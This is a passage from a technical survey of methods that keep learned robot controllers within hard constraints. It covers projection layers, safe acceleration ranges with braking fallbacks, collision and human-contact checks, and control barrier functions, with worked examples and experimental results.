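HardNet-Aff's cost was 8% higher than the penalty method's, but part of that increase comes from keeping the required distance, not from the layer. The last row shows a controller that engineers designed without considering obstacles, with a projection added afterwards. It also kept the required distance, but its cost was almost twice that of the policy trained with its constraints.

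### When the layer hides the error from training

Like projection, HardNet-Aff has zero gradients in some directions. Min and Azizan show this with a two-output network whose second output can be at most 0.9. They trained it on a single example with a target of (−0.5, 0.5), which is inside the allowed set, starting with the raw output outside the set. With a small learning rate, the constrained output moved along the boundary to (−0.5, 0.9) and stopped. Only the second output was still wrong, but its raw value was above the limit, so small changes to that value left the constrained output at 0.9.

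Adding a second example or raising the learning rate tenfold ended the stall. Min and Azizan argue that such stalls are rare when training uses many examples at once. They also suggest starting with a penalty and switching the layer on later. Their view may be too optimistic for projection in general, since projecting during training more than doubled the cost in the RAYEN experiments.

Schneider and Kuhn remove the flat directions with *soft-radial projection*. Measure the request u from an interior point, such as zero torque, and let q(u) be the result of ordinary rescaling. The layer returns r·q(u), where one choice of r is

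r = ε + (1 − ε)‖u‖² / (‖u‖² + λ)

This factor rises from ε towards 1 as the request gets longer. Ordinary rescaling returns the same command for (8, 6) and (16, 12), but with ε = 0.1 and λ = 25 the soft version returns (4.7, 3.5) for the first and (5.4, 4.1) for the second. Schneider and Kuhn prove universal approximation for the soft version too, even for functions that touch the boundary, because a function that stays slightly inside the set can approximate them closely enough.

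The layer changes even requests that were already allowed, turning (4, 3) into (2.2, 1.65), so it is unsuitable for a finished policy. To use 99% of the available torque in that direction, the network must output a vector of length 47. The gradient still shrinks towards zero as the raw output moves outwards, but never reaches it.

Schneider and Kuhn tested the layer on two business problems. The first was to divide money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. The average Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability, was 0.70 for soft-radial projection, 0.60 for RAYEN, 0.46 for an adapted HardNet and 0.44 for ordinary projection. The second was to distribute vehicles over 150 city zones. Ordinary projection served 72% of demand, and all the other methods served 84%. Ordinary projection had the worst result on both problems, which supports the concern about lost gradients.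 Soft-radial projection's advantage over RAYEN is less certain, since it appeared on only one problem and each average covers five runs.

### Linear limits that change with the input

HardNet-Aff can handle at most as many two-sided limits as there are outputs, because the rows of A must be linearly independent. The two motors already exceed this, since they need a limit on each torque and a third on the sum. The row for the sum is the other two rows added together, so AAᵀ has no inverse. Software can substitute a generalised inverse, but the result is only a compromise between the three corrections. It turns (8, 6) into (6, 5), which adds up to 11 and breaks the shared limit.

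CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, has no such restriction. If the raw output breaks a limit, the layer does the following:

1. List every group of inequalities that contains no more members than there are outputs.
2. For each group, find the point nearest to the raw output where all its inequalities hold with equality. A second network can shift this point along the boundary.
3. Discard the points that break any of the other inequalities.
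4. Return the remaining point that is nearest to the raw output.

For (8, 6), the shared limit alone gives (6, 4), which is allowed. The first motor's limit alone gives (7, 6), which is not allowed, and the two limits together give the corner (7, 3). The layer returns (6, 4) if the second network adds no shift. If any point satisfies all the linear inequalities, at least one of these groups defines a face or corner of the allowed set, so at least one point always survives step 3. The result satisfies the inequalities exactly, apart from rounding. Zhao and colleagues also prove universal approximation.

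The number of groups grows quickly with the number of inequalities and outputs. The two motors have eight one-sided inequalities and 36 groups. RAYEN's harder planning problem had 1,072 linear inequalities and 45 outputs, which would give about 10⁸⁰ groups of 45. Zhao and colleagues tested a much smaller problem, with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. CAffNet satisfied all the constraints and reached an average objective of −0.343, close to the optimum of −0.349. For 1,000 cases, CAffNet took 1.3 seconds, a conventional solver took 26 seconds, and HardNet took under 2 milliseconds. HardNet violated almost all the equations, by at most 0.014, but the problem did not meet HardNet's conditions.

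In a simulation of a wheeled robot among three obstacles, CAffNet broke no constraints and reached the neighbourhood of the goal. When the layer was added to a policy trained without it, the robot got stuck near an obstacle. A remaining drawback is that the command can jump when two candidate points are equally near.

### General convex sets: alternating between two easy projections

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) computes the true projection by splitting a difficult set into two easy ones. For the two motors, it would add two variables, the sum of the torques s and their difference d. The first set contains all points where s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. The second is a box, with x₁ and x₂ between −7 and 7 and s and d between −10 and 10. Projecting onto the first set takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the box means clipping each variable to its range.

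The Douglas–Rachford algorithm alternates between these steps and carries a correction from each round to the next. It converges to the projection if the set is convex and, roughly, some point satisfies all the inequalities with a margin. It also works for curved convex sets, such as friction limits, and sets that change with the input. The output comes from the step that enforces the equations, so they hold after any number of rounds, but the inequalities are guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. If the program stops early, s still equals the sum of the torques, but it may be 10.001, slightly over its bound.

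Grontas and colleagues tested problems with 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. They counted a solution as good if no violation exceeded 0.001 and the objective value was within 5% of the optimum. Πnet met both criteria on the vast majority of 1,024 test problems, while DC3's violations were too large for practical use. Πnet typically solved a single problem in 6.3 milliseconds, while a conventional solver took about 10 seconds. At that speed, Πnet could run in a planner that updates 100 times a second, but a control loop that sends 1,000 commands a second would need a smaller problem.

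They also planned paths for groups of vehicles, with limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. They left out collision avoidance between vehicles because the set of positions that keep two vehicles apart is not convex.

### Unions of convex sets

The space around an obstacle has the same difficulty. A robot can pass on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths goes through the obstacle. Engineers can describe such a space as a union of convex pieces. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) trains a second network, a classifier, to estimate the distance from the raw output to each piece. Fixed rules then give each piece a score of 0 if it already contains the output, 1 if the piece is empty, and a value strictly between 0 and 1 otherwise. The layer projects onto the piece with the lowest score.

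- A: at least one piece is non-empty, the check for empty pieces is correct, and the solver finds the projection.
- X: every input for which A holds, with any weights in either network.
- P: the output lies in the union.

Even a badly trained classifier can't break this guarantee, because an empty piece never gets the lowest score while a non-empty one exists. But it can still make the policy perform badly. If the layer always chose the nearest piece, its output would be at most twice as far from an allowed target as the raw output was. If the layer chooses the wrong piece, its output can be much further away.

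Chung and Kousik's test system was a mass moving along a line, with acceleration as the command. The network had to imitate a given controller while keeping position and speed inside a region made of two convex pieces. With ordinary training, the network had an imitation error of 0.000008 but often let the mass leave the region. A competing method, which repairs the network after training, made it safe with an error of 0.8. ShardNet was safe from the start and had an error of 0.3.

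A second test used regions learned by another network. These had between 5,325 and 13,251 pieces, even though the system has only two state variables. In simulations from 3,000 starting points, ShardNet never broke a constraint on the two verified regions. On the unverified region, 0.667% of runs broke the safety constraint and 0.167% reached a state where no command would keep the system inside the region.

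### Curved limits, one straight approximation at a time

Some constraints have no convenient split at all, such as the equations of a vehicle that turns as it drives. For these, Min and Azizan, with Andrea Goertzen and Kaveh Alim, developed HardNet++. It replaces the constraints with straight-line approximations at the current output, takes a step towards satisfying them, and repeats. If J contains the slopes of the constraints and r the current violations, the step is

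y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

Without ε, this is the HardNet step, which moves parallel to the boundaries of all satisfied constraints and so can get stuck before reaching a curved set. The ε term allows some movement across those boundaries and keeps the matrix invertible for any number of constraints.

The result is only approximate, as a simple example shows. Suppose the torques must satisfy x₁² + x₂² ≤ 64, so the torque vector can have length at most 8, and the request is (8, 6), which has length 10. With ε = 0, successive steps shorten it to 8.2, 8.002 and 8.0000004. The lengths converge very quickly to 8 but always remain slightly above it.

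The convergence proof requires smooth constraints, a large enough ε and a feasible point. It also requires the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means here that the violation always has a clear downhill direction until it reaches zero. Each step then reduces the squared violation by at least a fixed proportion. An elliptical obstacle can break this condition at its exact centre, where the violation has zero slope in every direction, so the obstacle constraint does not move a planned position away from that point.

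In the main experiment, a network planned ten steps for a simulated vehicle with one elliptical obstacle, a problem with 50 variables, 50 inequalities and 30 equations. HardNet++ ran 500 iterations per plan. Across 100 starting positions, the objective being minimized averaged 1.4% higher than with the conventional solver, compared with 13.6% higher for DC3. HardNet++'s largest violations were 0.006 for the obstacle, 0.010 for the command limits and 0.058 for the equations of motion. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly but violated the obstacle constraint by up to 0.066. Errors in the equations of motion also matter for safety, because the planned path can avoid the obstacle while the commands take the real vehicle off that path.

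### What "hard" means when the solver stops early

HardNet-Aff, CAffNet and rescaling perform a fixed sequence of calculations, so in exact arithmetic their outputs satisfy the constraints, but computers round their results. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so a torque with a limit of 10 newton-metres can exceed it by about a millionth of a newton-metre. That is too small to affect a motor, but a program that rejects every value above 10 will reject the torque, so it makes sense to set the layer's limit slightly lower. Rounding errors can be much larger in HardNet-Aff if two rows of A are nearly parallel, since the inverse of AAᵀ magnifies them.

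With Πnet and HardNet++, stopping early usually matters more than rounding. The number of iterations they need to reach a given tolerance can depend on the input, so if a program always stops after 500, the theorem alone doesn't establish that every output is within the tolerance. That also requires a bound on the speed of convergence that holds for all inputs in X. Without one, keeping violations below 0.001 on every test problem doesn't guarantee the same for other inputs. ShardNet computes its projection with a numerical solver, so its guarantee also holds only up to the solver's tolerance.

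The program can, however, check each output, as Convex-SKM-Net does, and send a backup command if the violation is above the tolerance. For inequalities, the designer can also tighten the limits by the tolerance. If the limit is 10 and the check allows an error of 0.001, giving the solver a limit of 9.999 keeps the command within 10. This doesn't work for equations, because any deviation violates them. Whether 0.001 is small depends on the units. An error of 0.001 radians in the shoulder of a one-metre arm moves the hand by a millimetre.

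### When no output is allowed

All of these methods assume that at least one output satisfies the constraints. That assumption fails when the joint is moving at 4 radians per second, half a radian from its stop. The torque would have to be −16 newton-metres or lower to halt the joint in time, but the motor can't go below −10.

HardNet-Aff's formula still returns a number. A raw output of 0 becomes −16, which breaks the torque limit. An output of −20 becomes −10, which respects the torque limit but doesn't stop the joint in time. An output of −12 becomes −14, which breaks both constraints. The result doesn't indicate a problem, so the program has to check for one separately. CAffNet has no candidates left after step 3, and Πnet and HardNet++ still violate the constraints to some degree however long they run. ShardNet gives every piece a score of 1, which makes the problem easy to detect. Chung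 and Kousik note that the controller then needs a backup policy to recover or to fail gracefully.

Even the best backup can only soften this joint's impact. To avoid it, the controller would have had to start braking earlier, while some commands still satisfied every limit.

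## Joint limits and collision-free paths: always keeping a safe way to stop

A controller has to check further ahead than its next command, or it may brake too late. Suppose a joint is at 0.95 radians and moving at 1 radian per second towards a limit of 1.00, and its motor can slow it by at most 5 radians per second squared. The controller sends a command every 10 milliseconds and checks only that the joint will still be within its range when the next one is due. The check passes, because the joint will then be at about 0.96 radians. But a joint with speed v and braking rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.10 radians. Only 0.05 radians remain, so the joint will hit its limit even under full braking. The check first fails 50 milliseconds later, when the joint is already at its limit and no command can stop it in time. It needed to start braking by 0.90 radians.

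In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, Kiemel and Kröger (2021) object that OptLayer's inequalities cover only the next step. They instead allow a command only if it has a *safe continuation*, a known sequence of future commands that keeps every constraint satisfied. For a robot arm, the obvious candidate is braking to a stop.

### A range of accelerations that never becomes empty

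In their method, the network outputs a number m between −1 and 1 for each joint. The program computes the lowest and highest accelerations that are safe at the next decision step, a_min and a_max, and sets

a = a_min + (1 + m)/2 · (a_max − a_min)

If the safe range is −5 to 2 radians per second squared, m = −1 gives −5, m = 0 gives −1.5 and m = 1 gives 2. Every output maps to a safe acceleration, and the network can still produce any acceleration in the range. Between decisions, the acceleration changes linearly. The program integrates the acceleration to get the speeds and positions that the joint's controller uses as targets.

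The difficult part is computing a_max (a_min is its mirror image). The joint has limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. The program finds the highest acceleration that each limit allows and takes the smallest of the four. For the position limit, the highest safe acceleration is the one after which the hardest possible braking brings the joint to zero speed exactly at the limit. If the joint starts at position p₀ with speed v₀ and arrives at time T, this means

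v₀ + ∫₀ᵀ a(t) dt = 0 and p₀ + v₀T + ∫₀ᵀ∫₀ᵗ a(s) ds dt = p_max

The jerk limit lengthens the stopping distance because braking takes time to reach full strength. With a limit of 100 radians per second cubed, the joint in the example would need 0.05 seconds to reach full braking and about 0.12 radians to stop, rather than 0.10.

Braking plans must also account for the time between decisions. A network that runs at 10 hertz can change its output only every 0.1 seconds, so it can't follow a plan that needs a change in between. Kiemel and Kröger first solve the equations as if braking could change at any moment. They then move the switching times one by one to the following decision step and solve again. They compared the result with Reflexxes, an existing library for fast robot motions that assumes continuous control. At 300 hertz the two gave almost identical motions, but at 10 hertz the Reflexxes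 motion exceeded both the position and the speed limit. The new formulas need no iterative solver and took 111 microseconds per joint on a desktop computer.

The guarantee has this form:

- A: the joint starts in a state with a non-empty safe range, and the program finishes each calculation in time.
- X: all network outputs between −1 and 1, at any decision frequency.
- P: the planned motion of each joint stays within its position, speed, acceleration and jerk limits at all times.

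Masses and friction do not appear under A, because P covers only the planned motion. The real joint follows the plan imperfectly, and in Kiemel and Kröger's recordings its acceleration deviates visibly from the planned one. So an engineer who wants the real joint to stay within its limits has to set them somewhat lower in the program. The guarantee also does not cover whether the motors have enough torque for the planned acceleration.

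#### How penalties compare

Kiemel and Kröger tested the method on a simulated KUKA iiwa, an industrial arm with seven joints. The task was to move all joints as fast as possible for five seconds, and the best way to do this is to swing each joint between its position limits. They trained other networks with penalties instead of the safe range. One kind of penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint broke a position or speed limit, and the other reduced the reward gradually once the position or speed passed half of its limit. Each row of the table covers 1,000 episodes, and all speeds and positions are fractions of the limit.

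| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed | Episodes with a violation | Highest position | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Safe range | 0.91 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Gradual penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | Penalty at the limit | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Safe range | 0.88 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Gradual penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
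| 20 | Penalty at the limit | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

The gradual penalty reduced violations by keeping the joints away from their limits, but this also cut the speed by almost half. The network with the safe range was faster and had no violations, and its average speed at 240 decisions per second was close to the best possible value of 0.92. Penalties are unusually hard to use on this task because it rewards the robot for working right at its limits. Other penalty weights would have produced other violation rates, but none would have guaranteed zero violations.

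Some planning methods still use penalties for joint limits. *RLMM-Flow* (2026), which plans for arms on mobile bases, subtracts reward when a joint leaves its range. Research on driving has moved from penalties to hard constraints. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) computes a feasible range of actions at every simulation step, so a learned driving policy can choose only manoeuvres within set comfort limits on acceleration and jerk.

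Because the safe range works at any decision frequency, the designer can choose the frequency that suits the task. Kiemel and Kröger also trained the arm to follow a rough trajectory while keeping a ball in place on a plate. The arm succeeded in 99.4% of simulated episodes at 20 decisions per second but in 0.5% at 240, partly because the joints cannot accurately follow such rapid changes in acceleration. A network trained in simulation controlled a real KUKA arm at 20 decisions per second, without further corrections for differences between the simulator and the robot.

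### Following a prescribed path

Industrial robots often have to follow a given path as fast as their joints allow. *Learning Time-optimized Path Tracking with or without Sensory Feedback* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) trains networks for this task with the same safe range of accelerations. At each step, the network receives the state of the joints and the next stretch of the path. The reward grows with the distance covered and shrinks with the deviation from the path. Staying on the path is therefore a soft constraint, while the safe range enforces the joint limits as hard constraints.

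On random paths, the simulated KUKA arm was on average 3.3 centimetres off the path, and the largest deviation in an episode averaged 7.5 centimetres. Giving accuracy more weight in the reward reduced the mean deviation to 2.7 centimetres but lengthened the average motion from 4.28 to 4.76 seconds. A conventional program called TOPP-RA followed the same paths almost perfectly in 3.36 seconds, but it doesn't limit jerk and needs to know the whole path in advance.

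Kiemel and Kröger later weakened the case for their own network in *Jerk-limited Traversal of One-dimensional Paths* (2024), which presents a method that uses no learning and does limit jerk. It was faster than the network on all three sets of test paths, by 2%, 22% and 27%, and more accurate on two of them. The network still has an advantage when the path changes during the motion or when the robot has to react to a sensor. In simulations with a ball on a plate, the ball fell off in every episode when the reward didn't account for it and in 0.3% of episodes when it did. The real arm also performed the task, with a touch panel measuring the ball's position.

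*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) takes paths from human demonstrations and adds a supervising controller meant to formally certify the motion. In a benchmark with static obstacles, the method stayed closer to the learned paths than one based on barrier functions, but its accelerations varied more. It also ran on a real Franka FR3 arm while someone pushed the arm by hand, with and without a moving obstacle.

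An arm that strays 7.5 centimetres from its path can hit something even though every joint is within its limits.

### Simulating the stop before each move

The safe range treats each joint separately, which is impossible for collisions and torques. Whether a hand hits the table depends on all the joints of the arm, and the torque that a shoulder needs depends on how far the elbow is stretched. Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, handle these constraints by simulating a stop before every move. Every 0.1 seconds, the program does the following:

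1. Turn the network's output into a motion for the next interval, using the safe range of accelerations.
2. Add a braking motion that brings all joints to a complete stop as quickly as the limits allow.
3. Simulate the whole sequence in a physics engine and look for collisions and excessive torques.
4. If there are none, carry out the network's motion and store the braking motion. Otherwise, carry out the next part of the braking motion stored earlier.

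The robot starts at rest, where it is safe. It leaves this state only once the program has found a safe way to stop again. If a later check fails, the robot can use the stored braking motion, which has already passed its own check. So the program never has to find a safe command in an emergency, and it doesn't matter how badly the network behaves. The guarantee has these parts:

- A: the robot starts at rest in a safe position, the program has the position and shape of every obstacle, no obstacle moves, the simulation matches the real robot up to the safety margin, and a robot that has stopped stays safe.
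- X: all network outputs, from the first random ones in training onwards.
- P: the robot never collides with an obstacle, with itself or with another robot under the same program, and its torques stay within their limits.

A robot on a fixed base satisfies the last assumption, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over.

#### Collisions, torques and lost performance

The main experiments simulated ARMAR-6, a humanoid robot with two arms. Each arm had to reach as many random target points as possible in eight seconds.

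| Collision check in training | Collision check in use | Targets reached | Episodes with a collision | Steps replaced by braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 18.57 | 64.8% | – |
| no | yes | 14.86 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| yes | yes | 16.08 | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| yes, with reward for the planned motion | yes | 17.60 | 0.0% | 7.0% |

Adding the check to a finished policy eliminated collisions, but the policy reached 20% fewer targets. Training with the check reduced this shortfall to 13%, because the network learned to avoid motions that end in braking. In the last row, Kiemel and Kröger calculated the reward from the planned motion instead of the actual motion, which lags behind it. This reduced the shortfall to 5%, although the policy without the check was trained without this change.

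The torque experiments used simulated KUKA arms with limits lowered by 40% to make violations likely. Without the torque check, 52.3% of episodes with one arm and 84.3% of episodes with two arms in a shared workspace exceeded a torque limit. The check reduced both figures to zero. With it, the single arm reached 8% fewer targets and the pair 27% fewer, but these policies had been trained without the check.

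#### How much of the margin was left

The program rejected any motion that brought two objects within 1 centimetre of each other, but in the hardest test, with an imaginary four-armed version of ARMAR-6, the smallest distance was only 0.19 centimetres. Kiemel and Kröger give two reasons. The program checked for collisions 100 times per simulated second, while they measured the distance 240 times, and it checked planned positions, while they measured actual ones. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 1 centimetre between two checks, so a shortfall of 0.81 centimetres is not surprising.

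They correctly point out that a larger safety distance can always compensate for this. But they chose the distance by hand, and a formal guarantee would require deriving it from a bound on the speed of the arms or on the tracking error. The absence of collisions is therefore partly an experimental result.

Computing time was the other limitation. With both checks, the slowest eight-second episode took 1.59 seconds to compute for one industrial arm, 4.23 seconds for ARMAR-6 and 12.88 seconds for the four-armed robot. With the collision check alone, the four-armed robot needed 7.82 seconds, which is under eight seconds in total, but it still missed the limit of 0.1 seconds per step. A late result need not be dangerous, since the program could treat it as a failed check and brake, but the robot would then stop often.

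Kiemel and Kröger ran one of the networks on a real KUKA arm with a monitor in front of it. After training, they rotated the monitor so that it blocked a target point. The network had no input describing the monitor and kept steering the arm toward the target, but the arm braked and stopped before touching the screen. The demonstration shows that the guarantee does not depend on what the network has learned, though the obstacle model has to contain the monitor in its new position.

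### Arms that stop and stay stopped

An arm that stops next to an obstacle may stay stuck there if the policy keeps outputting the same unsafe motion and the check keeps rejecting it. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a simulated Franka Panda arm that had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. The arm succeeded in 44% of episodes when the fallback was a plain stop, and in 66% when the fallback moved it away from nearby obstacles, even though that second fallback was active in only 4% of time steps.

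Their method uses a standard simulator to test about a thousand random joint positions in a region around the current one for collisions. It cuts away the parts of the region where it found collisions, then repeats the sampling and cutting until few enough samples collide. If the policy outputs a step that might leave the region, the program shortens the step without changing its direction, much like the rescaling of torques. Unlike the braking check, this method doesn't account for speed, so it relies on steps small enough that the arm can stop after each one.

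The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. If the statistical test passes, then with a probability of at least 99.5%, no more than 2% of the region's volume is in collision. Beaudin and colleagues convert this to a 2% chance of collision per step by assuming that the policy picks points evenly from the region, which a real policy does not do. The theorem also requires about 2,100 samples per test if its logarithm is the natural one, but the experiments used 1,024. Even a 2% chance of collision at every step would give almost no assurance over an episode of 1,000 steps.

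The measured results were much better than that. The unprotected policy was in collision during 31.3% of time steps and the protected one during 0.04%. Protection lowered the success rate from 73% to 66%. RAIL, an older method that plans with a simplified model of the arm, had collisions in 0.8% of time steps and a success rate of 53%.

Beaudin and colleagues then placed an obstacle in the usual path of a real xArm7 robot. Without protection, the robot hit something in all 25 runs and completed the task in 52% of them. With protection, it had no collisions in 25 runs and completed the task in 44% of them, but successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. In the failed runs, the arm typically moved back and forth, as the policy pushed it towards the obstacle and the fallback pushed it away. There were also no collisions in 20 more runs in which a camera estimated the obstacle's position.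 These results are encouraging, but 25 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about one run in ten.

### Obstacles that move

A moving obstacle can hit a robot that has stopped. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced braking with a second network, trained only to dodge. Before each action of the main network, the program simulates that action followed by N steps of dodging. If the simulation contains a collision, the dodging network takes over.

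The method prevents all collisions if the simulation matches reality and the program finds a collision-free dodge at least once every N + 1 steps. It can fail if the robot starts where a collision is unavoidable, if the simulation is too short to show a coming collision, or if the obstacles behave unexpectedly.

Kiemel and colleagues ran tests in three simulated scenes. In one, a model space station and an asteroid circle the robot on fixed orbits. In another, someone throws balls at it from random directions. In the third, a person reaches for random points without paying attention to the robot. The table gives the average time to a collision when the main network's actions are random.

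| Scene | No protection | Braking as the fallback | Dodging, two seconds simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station and asteroid | 2.6 s | 13.9 s | over 2,000 s |
| Balls | 3.3 s | 21.3 s | 160 s |
| Person | 3.4 s | 31.9 s | 72 s |

The figure for the person is low because the person's movements are unpredictable. When the program knew in advance where the person would reach, the time rose to over 2,000 seconds. Knowing the next throw hardly helped with the balls, because the robot has no position where they can't hit it.

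The simulations took two to five times as long as the motions, so a real robot could not have used them on that computer. Kiemel and colleagues instead trained a *risk network* to predict the chance of a collision, which took only 9% to 19% of the available time. The dodging network takes over when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. A lower threshold means fewer collisions but also fewer completed tasks. With one version of the risk network, lowering the threshold increased the average time between collisions from 96 to 191 seconds for the robot near the person, but reduced the targets it reached from 0.79 to 0.49 per second.

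A collision with a person every three minutes would be unacceptable in a factory, even if real people would probably try to get out of the way. Collision rates also varied a lot with the task. When the robot dropped balls into moving hoops near the same simulated person, more than 20,000 seconds passed between collisions. On a simplified version of the space scene, trained policies using a risk network collided every 4,325 seconds, and those using OptLayer's projection collided every 2,217 seconds. The researchers demonstrated only the space scene on a real KUKA arm, and they assumed the two objects moved exactly as in training.

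The hard guarantee no longer holds here, and P is now a collision rate measured in simulation. In *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that brings this work together, Kiemel (2024) also distinguishes braking, which strictly prevents collisions with static obstacles and with the robot itself, from the learned fallback, which reduces collisions with moving obstacles.

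### Stopping in time for people

A hard guarantee is still possible near people if it rules out the robot running into a person, but not a person walking into the stationary robot. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) uses braking as the safe continuation. The program computes every place the person's body could reach before the robot has stopped, rather than predicting what the person will do. If the robot's path could cross that region, the robot brakes.

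This rule makes a robot stop whenever someone comes close, which rules out tasks such as taking an object from a person's hand. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) allows contact if it is gentle enough. The limit depends on the type of contact, because a hand that can move away tolerates much more force than a hand trapped against a table. The program determines which type of contact is possible in each situation.

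*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies both rules to diffusion policies, which are networks that learn from human demonstrations and produce a short sequence of actions at a time by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The program joins these actions into a smooth path that stays within the joint limits. Up to 1,000 times a second, it checks the next piece of the motion followed by a stop. If the check fails, the arm slows or stops without leaving its path.

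Staying on the path matters because the policy knows only the situations in its demonstrations. If a safety filter pushes the arm aside, the policy may find itself in a position it has never seen. Römer and colleagues also keep speed out of the policy's inputs, so that a slow or stopped arm does not look unusual to it. Their guarantee has this form:

- A: the arm starts in a safe state, errors in the measured positions and in the arm's tracking stay within known bounds, the person's speed and acceleration stay within assumed limits, and the contact limits are right.
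- X: all action sequences that the policy produces.
- P: whenever contact with the person is possible, the arm has either stopped or carries no more kinetic energy than the limit allows.

The tests used a real Franka FR3 arm on three tasks, with 30 runs for each policy and setting. In the first task, the arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. In the second, it took blocks from a person's hand. In the third, it put a fork into a mouth. The measured runs of this third task used a hole in a printed face as the mouth, with an energy limit of a thousandth of a joule because the fork might touch an eye. A real person was fed only in a separate demonstration.

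Without the filter, the policies broke the safety rules in 56% of time steps and at least once in every run. With it, they never did, and the average success rate was about the same (79% without the filter and 80% with it). A violation means that harmful contact was possible, given how fast the person could have moved, not that the arm hit anyone. Since the filter uses the same definition, the lack of violations shows that it works as designed but does not test the assumptions about sensors and human speed.

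For the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a filter based on barrier functions, which steers the arm away from the person. The policy succeeded 43% of the time with this filter and 80% of the time with braking along the path. The barrier filter often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy could not recover. Braking along the path works well if the person soon moves away, but if a static obstacle blocks the path, the arm will wait in front of it until someone gives it a new path.

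## Barrier functions and constraint surfaces: never leaving the safe region

A controller can also keep a machine safe without planning a stop before each move, by limiting how fast the machine may approach the edge of the safe region and lowering that limit as the machine gets closer. The filter that pushed Römer and colleagues' robot arm away from people works this way.

### A speed limit that shrinks with the distance

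Let h be a function of the state that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. Forward invariance of the safe region means that h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

A classical result, Nagumo's theorem, gives a test for this. If h is smooth, the region is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point of its boundary. But a controller built on this test alone could drive at full speed until it touched the wall and would then have to stop dead. Demanding dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere goes too far in the other direction, because the robot could never move closer to the wall at all. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition between these extremes:

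dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0

A function h for which some command always satisfies this condition is a *control barrier function*. If h starts positive, commands that satisfy the condition keep it positive. This is because the derivative of e^(αt)·h is e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. So e^(αt)·h never falls below its starting value, and h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt).

Suppose the robot is 0.2 metres from the wall and α is 2 per second. The distance shrinks at the approach speed, so the condition allows at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres per second. At 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.2 metres per second. A robot that starts at 0.2 metres and always drives at the limit is 2.7 centimetres from the wall after one second and never reaches it. A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later.

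### One linear inequality per barrier

The condition is easy to enforce if the machine's equations have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the command. Most robots fit this form. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·f + ∇h·g·u, where ∇h contains the slopes of h, and the barrier condition becomes

(∇h·g)u ≥ −αh − ∇h·f

The functions f, g and h may be complicated, but once the state is known, everything except u is a number. The condition is then one linear inequality, so the projection formula for a single constraint applies. If the robot near the wall is commanded to move at 0.8 metres per second towards the wall and 0.3 along it, the filter returns 0.4 and 0.3. OptLayer's collision rule is also a barrier condition. In the example with a minimum gap of 5 centimetres, h is the gap minus 5 centimetres and α is 2.

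Ames and colleagues add the task to the same quadratic program. In one of their simulations, a car should hold a chosen speed but must keep its distance from the car ahead. The solver may relax the speed requirement but not the distance requirement, so when the two conflict, the car slows down.

The guarantee has this form:

- A: the equations and the measured state are correct, the machine starts in the safe region, the filter updates its command continuously, and in every safe state some available command satisfies the inequality.
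- X: all network outputs.
- P: h never becomes negative.

Real machines violate at least two of these assumptions, but the effect is often small. If the robot's actual speed can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.05 metres per second, the condition weakens to dh/dt ≥ −2h − 0.05, which lets h fall to −0.025. The robot could go 2.5 centimetres past the limit, so the designer should put the limit 2.5 centimetres in front of the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which a slightly larger region remains forward invariant despite disturbances.

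Holding each command for a fixed time is also harmless if the time is short. With α = 2, a robot that updates its speed every 0.1 seconds keeps at least 80% of the remaining distance in each step. If it updated only every 0.6 seconds, it could travel 0.24 metres between updates and hit the wall. Curved boundaries add an error. If a robot starts on the edge of a circular area with a radius of 1 metre and moves along the tangent at 1 metre per second, it is 0.05 millimetres outside after 0.01 seconds. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove for velocity-controlled systems that the largest violation of this kind shrinks to zero as the time step does.

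### When the command is an acceleration

Many machines cannot set their speed directly. If the command is an acceleration, the rate of change of the distance is still the current speed, so the command does not appear in the inequality. The filter can detect that the robot is moving too fast, but no command can change its speed instantly.

The *relative degree* of a constraint is the number of times one must differentiate it before the command appears. For a position limit it is 1 if the command is a velocity and 2 if it is an acceleration. The usual remedy is to turn the speed limit itself into a second barrier. Let d be the distance to the wall and v the approach speed. With α = 2 for both barriers:

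1. The first condition is v ≤ 2d, so define a new function e = 2d − v, which must stay non-negative.
2. Its rate of change is −2v − a, where a is the acceleration towards the wall.
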